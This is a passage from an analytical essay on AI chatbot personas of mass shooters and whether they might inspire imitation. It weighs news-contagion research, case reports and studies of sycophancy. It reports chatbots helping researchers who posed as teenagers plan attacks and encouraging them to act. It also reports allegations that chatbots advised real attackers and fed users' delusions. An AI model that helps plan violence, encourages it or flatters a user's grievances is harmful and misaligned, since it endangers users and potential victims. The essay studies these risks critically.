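No study appears to have measured whether naming attackers less often leads to fewer attacks. Hrach says he cannot tell from his research whether the trend toward naming them less has reduced mass shootings or even made them more likely.

Lankford's earlier figures suggest how difficult it would be to find out. He identified an explicit wish for fame in 18 of 219 American attackers, or 8%. Suppose that withholding names had deterred all 18 and nobody else. To distinguish an 8% fall from random variation, researchers would need a period in which they expected N attacks, where

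0.08 × N = 2 × √N, which gives N = 625.

At about five public mass shootings a year, that would take 125 years. Lankford counted only explicit statements, so the true share of fame-seekers may be higher. If the policy prevented 30% of attacks and nothing else affecting their number changed, nine years might be enough. Comparing regions, as in Austria, would not help much either, because news of a massacre reaches the whole country.

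The Christchurch attack shows that restraint by most newsrooms does not stop all imitation. The attacker had published a manifesto and broadcast the killings himself, and Lankford later studied seven people who copied him. More people might have copied him if every newspaper had printed his name and face, but we can't tell from one attack.

The case for withholding names therefore rests on attackers' own statements about fame and on an analogy with suicide. That may be enough to justify a voluntary rule that deprives readers of little, but it is not evidence that the rule works.

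### Objections to withholding names

Journalists learn to establish who did something before almost anything else, and some regard leaving out the name as a failure to inform the public. Erik Wemple, a media critic at The Washington Post, told Nieman Reports that suppressing information about attackers conflicts with the public's right to know. He also objects to sheriffs telling newsrooms what to print. Tom Teves replies that news organisations have kept silent about the kidnapping of their own correspondents, so they already accept that protecting a life can matter more than publishing a story. The comparison is limited, because those silences were temporary and protected a known person from an obvious danger. Lankford and Madfis make the stronger argument that under their proposal the public would still learn everything except the attacker's name and face.

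Naming attackers can also help hold institutions to account. Poynter (2017) argues that the Virginia Tech attacker's teachers might not have come forward about their earlier concerns if the press had not named him. A name also lets reporters search for previous violence and the source of the weapons, but they can do that without printing it, and a database of attackers depends more on their ages and histories than on their names appearing in headlines. The point about witnesses is harder to answer, because people who knew an attacker slightly may not recognise an anonymous description. This is a good reason to name an attacker early on, though not to repeat the name for years. Lankford and Madfis make no exception for it.

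Withholding an attacker's name may also leave room for rumour. After the 2012 Sandy Hook attack, journalists wrongly named the attacker's brother, and Poynter argues that publishing the right name corrects such mistakes. But the brother suffered because newsrooms rushed to name somebody, an error that a newspaper withholding names would not have made. If a false name is already spreading online, reporters can deny it, although the denial may convince fewer people if they won't say who the attacker was.

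The most practical objection is that anyone can find the name online. Lankford and Madfis expect names to leak, but argue that fame-seekers want their faces on every screen and would not settle for a few posts on a message board. That is plausible for someone who wants worldwide fame, but less so for someone who wants admiration from a small group, such as the part of the True Crime Community that made videos of the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

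Still, people may not have seen information that they could easily find. After a van attack in Toronto in 2018, news reports mentioned the obscure misogynist subculture the driver subscribed to. Nieman Reports notes that Google searches for it rose 20-fold in a day, though the material had already been online. The CJR researchers add that unfamiliar phrases from a manifesto are especially risky to print, because a search for one may return little except extremist pages.

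Many newsrooms limit their use of attackers' names instead of banning it. According to NPR's *Naming The Gunman Glorifies His Crimes* (2021), the American public radio network uses the name sparingly and concentrates on the victims. *Mass Shootings*, guidance from RTDNA, an association of broadcast journalists, recommends naming an attacker only when the name is critical to understanding the story. Kyle Clark, a television presenter in Denver, told Nieman Reports that names matter a great deal on the first day, when viewers may have information to offer, and less as an investigation goes on. This approach answers the best objections to withholding names, but it would still give an attacker who wants fame a day of it.

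### An editor, a public and a fixed text

All of these guidelines depend on an editor who reads the story before publication and has the authority to change it. WHO, for example, asks journalists to move a suicide story down the running order and to work with whoever writes the headline to keep the method out of it.

The rules on prominence and fame also assume that many people see the same coverage. A front page matters because thousands of people see it, and an attacker can look forward to fame only if he expects strangers to know who he is. Leaving out a name or a method works only if the text stays as the journalist wrote it. Fixed text also let researchers check 288 Ghanaian reports against WHO's rules, because every reader of a report saw the same words.

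WHO advises news sites to switch off readers' comments under stories about a particular suicide, or else to monitor them. A conversation with an AI persona of an attacker resembles the comments more than the story, because the user writes part of it and no editor reads the replies before they appear. Usually only the user sees the replies.

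## Attacker personas and the people who use them

Outsiders know very little about what people say to attacker personas, because the conversations are private. They can see the public profiles and the chat count on each, and journalists and researchers have counted some of these. Police, courts and reporters have also revealed the chats of several people who went on to commit violence, but none of those chats appears to have been with an attacker persona.

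### What searches have found

Besides the Columbine persona with more than 157,000 chats, Futurism found several personas of the Sandy Hook attacker in 2024, the most used with over 27,000 chats. Its reporters could open all of these characters from a test account with its age set to 14. Other characters spoke as children murdered at Sandy Hook, Columbine, Uvalde and a school in Belgrade, and some appeared as ghosts or angels. The character based on the youngest child, a six-year-old, had nearly 16,000 chats.

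When Futurism looked at the site again in March 2026, the remaining personas used the attackers' full names and pictures. Some were of men and boys who carried out school shootings in the 1990s, before any of today's teenagers were born. Another was of someone who had attacked an adult education centre in Sweden a year earlier, so people evidently make personas of recent attackers as well as older ones.

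The chat counts don't reveal how many people used these characters. One maker's profile displayed 244,500 chats, which Futurism took to be the maker's own. Character.AI had been open to the public for about 820 days at that point, so the maker would have averaged about 300 a day. Nobody holds 300 separate conversations a day for over two years, but a very heavy user might send 300 messages. The counter therefore probably records something closer to messages than to conversations. (The figure might instead be the total for everyone who had talked to that maker's characters, several of which had tens of thousands of chats each.)

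If the counter does record messages, the number of people behind the Columbine persona's total depends on how many messages each of them sent:

people = 157,400 / average messages per person

If users sent an average of 20 messages each, about 7,900 people used the character; if they averaged 500, about 315 did. Nobody outside the company knows the average, and a few devoted users could raise it a lot. The total also includes people who opened the character out of curiosity or to investigate it and left after a message or two.

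Graphika tried to count the characters by searching Character.AI and four other platforms for keywords about violent extremism, and looked for characters that were active at the end of January 2025. None of the five platforms had more than 50 violent extremist characters, out of tens or hundreds of thousands made by users. Only some of these were attacker personas, because the category also included six versions of Adolf Hitler, a dozen racist and antisemitic caricatures, and celebrities recast as Nazis. Close to a dozen characters, all made within two months of the killing, portrayed the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in New York in December 2024.

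A keyword search gives only a minimum count of these characters, because it misses any whose profile lacks the researcher's search terms. Graphika noticed that some makers disguised the names of the people they portrayed, and Futurism found simulations of real school shootings under titles as vague as "Texas School". A platform may also block certain search terms, which hides the matching characters without deleting them. Searches also miss characters that their makers keep private. The school-shooting researcher David Riedman warns in *Algorithmic extremism with AI-powered radicalization tools* that companion apps make it easy for children to build a personal chatbot of the Sandy Hook attacker. Such a chatbot might never have a public profile.

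Comparing the two inquiries gives some idea of how much a search can miss. In December 2024, a single Character.AI account held more than 20 characters, almost all of them based on young murderers. Less than two months later, Graphika found at most 50 extremist characters of every kind on the whole platform. Either that one account supplied a large part of them or the search overlooked many. (Character.AI had removed a few in between, and Graphika may not have counted every murderer as an extremist.)

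Even if the true number were ten times Graphika's maximum, attacker personas would make up only 0.5% of the characters on these platforms (500 out of 100,000). Their share of the time people spend with characters could be higher, because one popular persona can attract more conversation than thousands that nobody opens.

### Why people talk to them

Nobody appears to have surveyed the users, so researchers have to infer their motives from profiles, tags and comments, which reveal more about the people who make the characters than about those who talk to them.

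Fandom is the best documented motive. Graphika found that members of the True Crime Community (TCC) had taken up chatbots as another way to pursue their existing interest. One maker's page, described as "TCC for everyone", offered personas of mass shooters and serial killers, all with tags that suggested sexual role-play. The appeal of other personas is more romantic than sexual. Futurism found one that presented a Columbine attacker as a gentle boyfriend who likes to cuddle, and another that advertised a boy who attacked his middle school in 1996 as "caring, sweet and violent".

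Some scenes leave out the attack. In one, the user is the Sandy Hook attacker's babysitter, and in another, he plays a dance game in an arcade. These scenes would suit the fans Herberhold calls Romanticizers. A user is unlikely to learn how to plan a massacre from them, but might come to see the attacker as a sweet, misunderstood boy, much as some of his admirers already do.

The personas that offer help with depression or anger could attract a different kind of user. Someone who confides in a persona of a Columbine attacker about wanting to hurt classmates is more worrying than someone who flirts with it. But the offers come from the personas' makers, and there is no evidence of how many users accept them.

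Curiosity probably accounts for a large share of the users, if not of the messages. Allen suggests that many people simply want the novelty of talking to a notorious killer. The platform itself can encourage this. The persona on Character.AI's homepage had nearly six times as many chats as the busiest Sandy Hook one, and the recommendation may have brought in people who would never have searched for a school shooter. (It may also work the other way, if the software recommends whatever is already popular.)

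Other characters seem to exist to offend. Graphika found at least three that impersonated George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, and users had left abusive comments underneath. It judged that characters which repeat extremist ideology without any sexual purpose were mostly made by individuals, not by an organised community. Some attacker personas are presumably similar jokes, made by people who enjoy the outrage and have no particular interest in the attacker.

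The maker who claimed an educational purpose in 2024 also described the man who killed six people near a Californian university in 2014, using a phrase that echoed the killer's manifesto. An admirer would recognise the phrase at once, but it would teach nothing to a student who didn't know about the attack. A persona could in principle help a student understand how an attacker justified himself, but neither Futurism nor Graphika describes one that a teacher would want to use.

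Graphika found people on these platforms posting their chat logs as trophies, demonstrations, or stories for others to read. Researchers could learn something about motives from the logs, but people choose which ones to post, and a user quietly working himself up to an attack would probably not post his.

### Allen's case against a general link

Allen sees no reason to believe that talking to these characters generally leads to violence. Killers fascinated people long before chatbots, and some women wrote love letters to a notorious serial killer. Allen also cites research showing that violent video games do not make the average user more prone to violence, and the same may be true of chatbots. On this view, the personas are distasteful and raise real questions about moderation and child safety, but are not a significant cause of attacks.

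A study that finds no average effect could still miss a rare one. If a game made one player in a million violent, a study of several thousand players would find nothing. Allen accepts that chatbots may have rare effects of this kind on people with severe mental illness, and gives earlier examples from film, fiction and music. The man who shot President Reagan in 1981 was obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver*, which a vast audience had watched without committing similar attacks.

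Unlike filmgoers, the people who talk to attacker personas are not a general audience. Some of them seek out a killer when they are already thinking about violence, so a larger share of them than of filmgoers can be expected to become violent later, regardless of the personas' effect. This makes the comparison with films and games less reassuring, but it also means a few violent users would not prove Allen wrong.

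Langman agrees with much of this, but he suggested that indifference, as well as encouragement, could lower the threshold. He told Futurism that even an indifferent reply might seem like "tacit permission". Films don't reply to their viewers, so research on films cannot settle whether he is right.

He also raised a possible harm unrelated to imitation, which is that a teenager who spends hours a day on the site isn't spending them with friends, on a sports team or in a theatre club. That may well matter, but it would matter just as much if the character weren't an attacker.

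### Violent acts that involved chatbots

Among the best-known cases, the one at Windsor Castle in 2021 comes closest to involving an attacker persona, but the chatbot played a companion character and did not represent an earlier attacker. The man responsible believed that this AI girlfriend was an angel and that he was a Sith Lord, a villain from the *Star Wars* films, whose destiny was to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. If he was imitating anyone, it was a film character. His later conviction for treason establishes what he did and intended, but it doesn't show that he would have stayed at home without the chatbot.

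The man accused of the April 2025 attack at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured six, used ChatGPT, a general assistant. Mother Jones reports that a local television station obtained his chats from a state attorney's office. They contained suicidal thoughts, questions about what had happened to school shooters in court, and a request for practical help minutes before the shooting began. The chats are strong evidence of what he asked and what ChatGPT answered, but we can't tell from them whether he would have attacked without the answers. OpenAI identified the account after the attack and gave it to the police, but WLRN (2026), a Florida public radio station, reported that it was unclear whether the company's system had flagged it earlier.

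His questions about earlier shooters are the part of the logs most relevant to imitation. They suggest he was comparing himself with those shooters, or at least wondering whether he would share their fate. People can also get that kind of information from an old newspaper or from a general assistant that isn't playing a persona.

The Finnish attack that ASIS International cites came a month later, when a boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala. He too had used ChatGPT. Mother Jones, relying on a CNN report about court documents, says he used it for nearly four months and made hundreds of queries, some of them about mass killings. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*, citing extremism researchers, gives the period as more than six months and adds that he sent a local newspaper a manifesto that ChatGPT had helped him write. The discrepancy matters less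 than whether he had decided to attack before he began asking questions. Both accounts describe a chatbot that helped with a plan, but neither establishes this or shows where the plan came from.

The most serious allegations concern the attack in Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026, in which eight people and the attacker died. Some facts are undisputed. OpenAI's review system flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because she had described scenarios of gun violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. She then used a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

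It is less certain what she discussed on that second account. In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it said were conversations in which ChatGPT gave her advice about mass killing. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. OpenAI had not answered requests for comment, and the police, whose investigation was still open, did not say whether they had seen the chats. Dupré's *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026) concludes from the magazine's report that the chatbot had apparently been her close confidant for months.

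Survivors and families who are suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT induced her to attack, which is a much stronger claim than that it advised her (The Guardian, 2026). She had stayed in a psychiatric hospital well before OpenAI banned her first account, and police had at one point taken guns from her home. An inquest will examine the part AI played, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Herberhold links her to the True Crime Community, so it is reasonable to ask whether she also talked to attacker personas, but none of the published accounts suggests that she did.

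In several other cases, the user had formed a relationship with a chatbot that had a name and a personality. A man in Connecticut who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 called his chatbot "Bobby", and it had allegedly fed his belief that his mother was trying to poison him. Police shot dead another man, who was holding a knife, a week after he became convinced that OpenAI had murdered a ChatGPT persona he called Juliet. A lawsuit over a third man's death alleges that Google's Gemini, a general assistant, exploited his attachment to it and sent him on an armed trip towards Miami airport. These cases suggest that a chatbot doesn't need to resemble a killer to become part of a violent delusion. The first two men seem to have been drawn to their chatbots because the chatbots took their side.

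Few cases come from the character platforms. Allen mentions a Texas lawsuit, filed in December 2024, over a Character.AI chatbot that allegedly told a 17-year-old that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Allen does not describe that character as an attacker persona. In France, another teenager allegedly prepared a jihadist attack with ChatGPT's help before the authorities stopped him. He claims that the chatbot helped to radicalise him, though as a defendant he has an obvious reason to blame it.

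In July 2026, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) analysed a group of attacks, including Pirkkala, Tumbler Ridge and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs, California, as examples of how general-purpose chatbots may contribute to radicalisation. According to The New Republic, GNET has documented at least five cases of attackers who consulted chatbots, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland.

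A 2026 report by Everytown for Gun Safety, an American campaign group, makes the broader claim that AI is making mass shootings worse and that people increasingly use it to carry out violence, according to a summary by an Ohio radio station (WMAN's *AI Report*, 2026). It highlights the Florida State case. But as more people use chatbots, more attackers will too. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, so some attackers would be among them even if it had never influenced anyone. To show that chatbots make shootings worse, Everytown would need evidence that attacks have become more frequent or more deadly than they would have been without chatbots.

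Threat assessment specialists see cases that never become public. One told Mother Jones about half a dozen recent cases in which insecure people got a feeling of power from the technical information a chatbot gave them. Most involved possible violence in corporate workplaces, not teenagers who admire school shooters. Another specialist cautioned that individual cases don't prove that the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences.

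### The claim that would-be attackers have used personas

Allen cites Matt Kriner, the executive director of the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism, as saying that would-be attackers have already re-created the Columbine attackers as chatbots and talked to them. Allen gives no names, dates or places, and that sentence seems to be the only public record of Kriner's claim. No court record, police statement or news report appears to document such a case.

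Kriner may still be right. Specialists in extremism sometimes learn of confidential investigations, and a plot that police stop early may never reach a court. A search of public profiles might have missed any chatbots that the would-be attackers built themselves. An investigator who asks OpenAI for a suspect's records may not think to ask a character platform as well.

Even a confirmed case would leave open whether the user chose a target before making the character. If he did, the persona might have encouraged him, or he might only have used it to pass the time before the attack.

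The lack of documented cases puts only a loose limit on the danger. Suppose that N people have used attacker personas and that none of them has carried out an attack. If the risk for each user were 3/N, the chance of seeing no attacks would be

(1 − 3/N)^N ≈ 0.05

A risk much higher than 3/N is therefore unlikely, but a lower one is quite possible. For comparison, the 46 school shootings in Peterson and Densley's data, among roughly 100 million students, give an ordinary risk of about 1 in 2.2 million.

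| People who have used attacker personas | Highest risk that fits with no attacks | Compared with students in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 6,500 times |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 650 times |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 65 times |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 6.5 times |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true risk may be no higher than for anyone else. The comparison is rough because the figure for students covers their whole time at school, while the personas have existed for only a few years. It also assumes that the public would have heard if an attacker had used a persona, which is doubtful.

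Even so, the table supports Allen on the main point. If at least 10,000 people have used these characters, all but a very few of those users are harmless. But the same record would be consistent with either a large increase in risk for those few or no increase at all. Character.AI could narrow that range by publishing how many people have talked to its attacker personas, which it does not appear to have done.

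## Mechanisms that depend on publicity

No public record shows that an attacker talked to an attacker persona before an attack, so the fear that personas could inspire copycats rests largely on a comparison with news coverage. Coverage can tell millions of people about an attack at once, show them that attackers become famous, and reveal the attackers' methods. A chatbot might do some of this too, but in private and for one user at a time.

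### Salience

Salience is how readily something comes to mind. Most people have no direct knowledge of a mass shooting, and *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans’ engagement with gun policy* describes national coverage as a key way for those outside the area to learn of one. If salience leads to imitation, attacks should become more common soon after heavy coverage and less common as the coverage fades. Naming the attacker should make little difference, because any prominent story would bring the act to mind.

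Jetter and Walker came closest to testing this, since they tried to isolate the effect of the amount of coverage. The television bulletin they measured averages about 8 million viewers and carried at least one item about a shooting on 468 of the 1,205 days in their sample. Attacker personas reach far fewer people. Even on a generous estimate, the busiest known Columbine persona had about 7,900 users over its whole existence, roughly a thousandth of the bulletin's average audience on one evening.

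Most of those users also sought out the persona. Someone who searches for a killer's name is already thinking about him, so the persona can do little to bring the attack to mind. It might keep the attack in mind for longer if the person returns every day for months after news coverage has ended. A platform can also give a persona some of the prominence of a front-page story by recommending it, as Character.AI's homepage did with a Columbine persona. Without such a recommendation, the salience effect of media coverage carries over only weakly to personas, because their audience is small and already knows about the attack.

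### Why a lack of clusters would not clear personas

If personas cause some attacks, those attacks would be scattered over time, because users start using the personas at different times and people who copy an earlier attacker often take years to act.

Let λ be the number of attacks a year without personas and μ the number that personas add. If both kinds happen at random, independent times, the two streams combine into a single random stream with a rate of λ + μ. The wait W for the next attack, with t in years, then follows

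P(W > t) = e^(−(λ + μ)t)

Attacks would happen more often, but one attack would still not make another more likely in the following days. King and Jacobson found that mass killings of each type were memoryless in this sense.

If there were five attacks a year and personas caused one more, the average gap between attacks would shrink from 73 days to 61. A self-exciting model like that of Towers and colleagues would include the whole increase in its moving baseline and estimate that attacks triggered no others. That estimate would be correct under the model's definition of triggering, even though personas had caused one attack in six.

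The effect would also be slow to show up in the annual number of attacks. At five attacks a year, a 20% rise would take about 20 years to stand out from random variation, even if nothing else changed the rate.

Most of the data in the existing studies come from before late 2022, when Character.AI opened to the public. Some analyses also exclude old attackers by design. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* found that media coverage was associated with later incidents, but it considered only coverage of the most recent incident. It would have missed any influence from someone who attacked a school in 1996, whose persona people can talk to today.

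Personas could still produce a cluster of attacks if many people started using one at the same time. Chatbots imitating the man accused of killing a health insurance executive appeared within weeks of the killing and might have had that effect. But news coverage was also widespread then, so if a user had attacked someone that month, the timing could not have shown whether the chatbot or the coverage had influenced the attacker.

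The absence of clusters is therefore about as likely if personas cause one attack a year as if they cause none, so it is weak evidence either way. The difficulty of detecting an effect does not support critics of personas either, because there may be no effect. Researchers might learn more by studying something more common than attacks, such as threats against schools, if they could find out which of the people making the threats had used a persona.

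### Notoriety

Coverage also shows potential attackers what happens to people who kill. In *Mass shootings: The role of the media in promoting generalized imitation*, the behaviour analysts James Meindl and Jonathan Ivy (2017) call contagion a "convenient metaphor" that describes the spread of a behaviour over time without explaining how it spreads. They instead propose generalized imitation, a learned tendency to copy what other people do, including acts the copier has never tried or been rewarded for. Generalized imitation requires a model to copy, and Meindl and Ivy (2018) argue in *Reducing Media-Induced Mass Killings* that news reports supply one.

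Their later work with two colleagues, *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting*, focuses on attackers who want fame. It suggests that these attackers learn rules from the media: an attack brings attention at once, the attention lasts, and getting it takes no unusual talent. A person can also infer a rule that nobody has stated. If killing brings attention and not killing brings none, he may conclude that killing more people will bring more.

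On this account, the harm should come mainly from stories that make the attacker famous and be concentrated among people who badly want attention. The main evidence is still what fame-seeking attackers have said about themselves.

A persona uses the attacker's name and face. Futurism reports that CNN found a persona of the Uvalde attacker that used a selfie he had taken. Lankford and Madfis propose that the press withhold an attacker's identity, including any "likenesses", and report everything else. But a persona keeps the identity, and much of the rest is made up. RTDNA advises broadcasters to summarise an attacker's statements because airing them in full could serve a "bid for glory", whereas a persona will speak as the attacker for as long as the user likes.

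Whether a persona restores the publicity that newsrooms withhold depends on who sees it. People usually have to know an attacker's name to search for his persona, so it does little to make him known to the general public. But a would-be attacker who already follows earlier killers could easily find it, and whether notoriety works as a reward depends on what he expects to happen to him.

Someone planning an attack may believe that fans will turn him into a chatbot afterwards. This belief makes the attack more likely only if he wants to become a character and the prospect adds to the attention he already expects. While television and newspapers still name attackers, it probably adds little, because someone who expects widespread news coverage gains almost nothing from a few thousand users on one website.

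The more closely newsrooms followed the guidelines and withheld attackers' names, the more personas could matter. If every newsroom did so, fans would supply much of an attacker's remaining personal fame, and personas could be a larger part of it. Lankford and Madfis would probably doubt that this remaining fame could motivate many people. They say message-board posts would not satisfy a fame-seeker, and a chatbot on a character platform is similar to such posts. They add that attention from major outlets may itself serve as proof of status.

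Some attackers did want fans. Langman quotes the journal of a man who killed three people at a Pennsylvania supermarket in 2017. The man wondered whether girls would become obsessed with him and expected to attract "cult followers". Futurism found a persona of him in March 2026. The Sandy Hook attacker, who now has several personas, had remarked online on how many fans mass murderers have. A chatbot made by admirers is close to what the Pennsylvania attacker described, although both men attacked years before Character.AI existed.

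All the attackers in Lankford's and Langman's studies of fame-seeking also acted before AI personas of attackers existed, so their statements can't show whether anyone would kill to become a persona. The statements do show that some attackers looked forward to being portrayed by other people. The Columbine attackers discussed which director might film their story, and a student who attacked a college in Massachusetts in 1992 hoped, while in jail, for a film about the killings.

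Future attackers might dislike how AI personas portray people like them. A man who wanted the world to fear him could be portrayed as a gentle boyfriend who likes to cuddle, or as a boy with a babysitter. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* suggests a similar deterrent, in which publicity would link attacks with unflattering facts, such as many attackers' history of domestic abuse. It adds that this would work only with qualities that potential attackers themselves dislike. Ridicule might deter some of them, but others seem to value being remembered in any way. The man who attacked a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, told a psychiatrist that people had turned him into a "super villain" and that at least they remembered him, according to Literary Hub's *The Powerful Impact of Digital Media on Mass Shootings*.

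Public chat counts may make the reward look bigger than it is. A teenager might reasonably assume that 157,000 chats came from a large number of people, although a few hundred devoted users could have produced them.

It is unknown how far the appeal of notoriety extends to AI personas. Personas display the signs of fame, and they could offer a would-be attacker a kind of following that the news does not. But nobody has shown that the prospect of becoming a persona has influenced an attacker, and news coverage currently offers much more fame.

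### Method information

A report can also make an act easier to copy by describing how someone did it. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, which examines a century of suicide reporting, explains that such details can help a vulnerable reader decide more quickly. It cites interviews with survivors of one suicide method, nearly all of whom had learned of the method from the press. If this mechanism operates, later acts should use methods similar to the reported one, as suicides after a celebrity's death often do.

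The evidence is weaker for mass killing. Langman found that most of the attackers he studied were not learning tactics from their role models. Mohiyeddini cites the criminologist Ray Surette's conclusion that copying is more common in property crime, where the media can supply usable instructions, than in violence that expresses a feeling or grievance. Most people who don't commit massacres refrain because they don't want to kill anyone, not because they lack instructions.

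Information and motive can be hard to separate. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* reports that 77% of mass shooters spent at least a week planning, and suggests that solving practical problems may be rewarding in itself, especially for an isolated person with little else to enjoy. *Forensic psychiatry in the age of the internet* describes an adolescent who planned a mass shooting using online forums, which may also have prompted him to consider it. Answers to practical questions could therefore keep someone interested in an attack even if he could have found the same facts elsewhere.

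A chatbot can supply method information more easily than a news story can, because the user can ask for whatever the story left out. But the danger comes from what the underlying model will disclose, whether or not it is speaking as an attacker. For example, Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks. The ten included general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, along with Character.AI and Replika, which offer companion characters.

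CNN found that Character.AI's characters assisted with requests about targets and weapons 83.3% of the time. Perplexity and Meta AI, which were not using killer personas, assisted more often, in 100% and 97% of their responses, ASIS International reports. Futurism still called Character.AI the worst offender. Character.AI stood out for encouraging users to carry out attacks, which it did in seven cases. Encouragement is a separate problem from disclosing information, and a user could encounter it without asking for instructions.

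Claude and Snapchat's My AI, by contrast, refused most requests. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety programme, takes Claude's refusals as proof that developers can build effective safeguards. If a model refused as consistently while playing a character, even a persona of the most notorious attacker would add little to what a user could learn about methods.

The test can't show whether playing an attacker makes a model more willing to disclose information, because the ten products also differ in their models and safeguards. To find out, a developer would have to ask one model the same questions with and without the character's description and compare how often it refuses. The persona might make refusals more or less common, since an attacker's name could also trigger stricter filtering. A persona's account of "its" attack is also likely to mix facts from the training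 text with invention, so it may be less reliable than an old newspaper.

The concern about news coverage spreading method information therefore applies strongly to chatbots that disclose it, and chatbots may make the information easier to get. But there is no evidence that attacker personas are worse than general assistants in this respect. Deleting every persona of a killer would still leave the information available from any assistant that discloses it.

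### News about the personas

Personas can also spread an attacker's fame by becoming news themselves. Journalists have good reason to write about them, and Character.AI deleted some of the characters only after Futurism asked about them. But the stories can put an attacker's name back in the news after the press had stopped printing it.

Futurism's March 2026 article names 15 killers, including five who attacked schools in the 1990s. Few of those five would otherwise have been in the news that week, and a reader who had never heard of them could now look them up. The rules that Lankford and Madfis propose would have required the article to omit all the killers' names. Graphika likewise named the man accused of killing the insurance executive in the headline of a post about its contribution to a Forbes story on chatbots based on him. Two of the chatbots were still active when Forbes published.

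Readers of such stories also learn that the characters exist and are easy to find. Some will look for them out of curiosity, as people looked up an obscure subculture when reports of the Toronto van attack mentioned it. A would-be attacker who doesn't use character platforms could learn from the news that fans turn killers into chatbots, and come to expect the same treatment. Coverage of the personas might therefore do more than the personas themselves to make them seem like a reward.

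Publicity mechanisms apply strongly to news stories about AI personas of attackers, because these stories are themselves media coverage and reach the same large audience at the same time. But the same doubts about whether coverage causes attacks also apply, and personas receive little coverage. On the day of the San Bernardino attack in December 2015, shootings took up 96% of the airtime given to main items on ABC's evening bulletin, more attention than any story about a chatbot is likely to get.

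Reporters can avoid most of the risk without losing much from their stories. Futurism had to tell Character.AI exactly which characters it had found, but its readers could have understood the company's failure from a description of the attacks and the number of chats.

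## Mechanisms that depend on conversation

Unlike a news story, an attacker persona replies to its user, for as long as the user wants to continue. A user who is drifting towards violence might identify with the attacker, grow attached to the character, take its replies as encouragement, or use it to role-play an attack. None of this needs an audience, so a persona could affect its user even if it does little for the attacker's fame.

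### Identification and attachment

Identifying with a character or taking on their viewpoint can shift a reader's attitudes. In *Identification as a Mechanism of Narrative Persuasion*, de Graaf, Hoeken and colleagues (2012) gave people the same story told from one of two characters' viewpoints. Readers identified more with the character whose viewpoint they read, and their attitudes moved towards that character's. Such effects are usually modest. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives*, found average correlations of 0.17 to 0.19 between exposure to a story and the beliefs, attitudes and intentions it favoured. Only five of the studies they pooled measured behaviour.

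A chat with a persona is an odd way to get a user to identify with an attacker, because the user usually plays someone else. In the scenes Futurism described, he plays a babysitter, a friend or a partner, and sees the attacker from outside. An attacker's own diary would bring him closer to the attacker's viewpoint, but it can't respond to him. If he tells a persona that he feels just as the attacker did, the persona may agree, and someone who already hopes to resemble a killer might value that a great deal.

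An attachment to the character, or parasocial relationship, seems the more likely result. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) describe how it can build up. The user says something slightly affectionate, the chatbot accepts it, and the user goes a little further next time. They tested eight models from four companies in conversations of up to 12 exchanges, with another model playing four invented users, from a 22-year-old student to a 58-year-old widower. The users increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, declared affection for it or came to depend on it. When the users did all three, six of the eight models reinforced the relationship significantly more than they did in ordinary conversations.

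The size of that effect is uncertain, because the two models that scored the transcripts disagreed on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. The experiment also involved general assistants and no human users. Singh and colleagues cite several studies of real users that link companion chatbots to greater loneliness, and others in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as human contact did. Lonely people may also be more likely to start using a companion chatbot.

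People's attachment to a chatbot may depend less on its character than on the time they spend with it. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, the users saw it much as they saw the companions they had chosen. If that holds for attacker personas, a user could become just as attached to a character with no connection to any killing.

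A user can be attached to a persona without sharing the attacker's goals. The people Herberhold calls Romanticizers, for example, often say they don't condone violence. The attachment would matter most if it led the user to take the character's replies more seriously, so its effect depends on the content of those replies.

### Agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when the user is wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed what users said they had done about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that every one of these writers had, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

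Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

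The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how that person might see it. For a user with a grievance against his classmates, this omission might do more harm than the chatbot's praise. But the experiment deliberately used minor conflicts, and refusing to apologise to a friend doesn't imply being willing to injure them.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. An honest source draws examples, d, from the world as it is, with probability p(d | true process), while a sycophantic source draws them as if the user's hypothesis, h*, were correct, with probability p(d | h*). Every example can be true, but the user never sees the ones that would count against the hypothesis.

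Suppose that a boy thinks it equally likely that his whole class despises him and that it doesn't. He describes his year to a chatbot, which picks out five incidents that fit his fear. If he treats each incident as independent evidence, twice as likely if the class does despise him, then

odds = 1 × 2⁵ = 32 to 1

He is now 97% sure, but the odds should still be even, because the chatbot would have found five such incidents either way.

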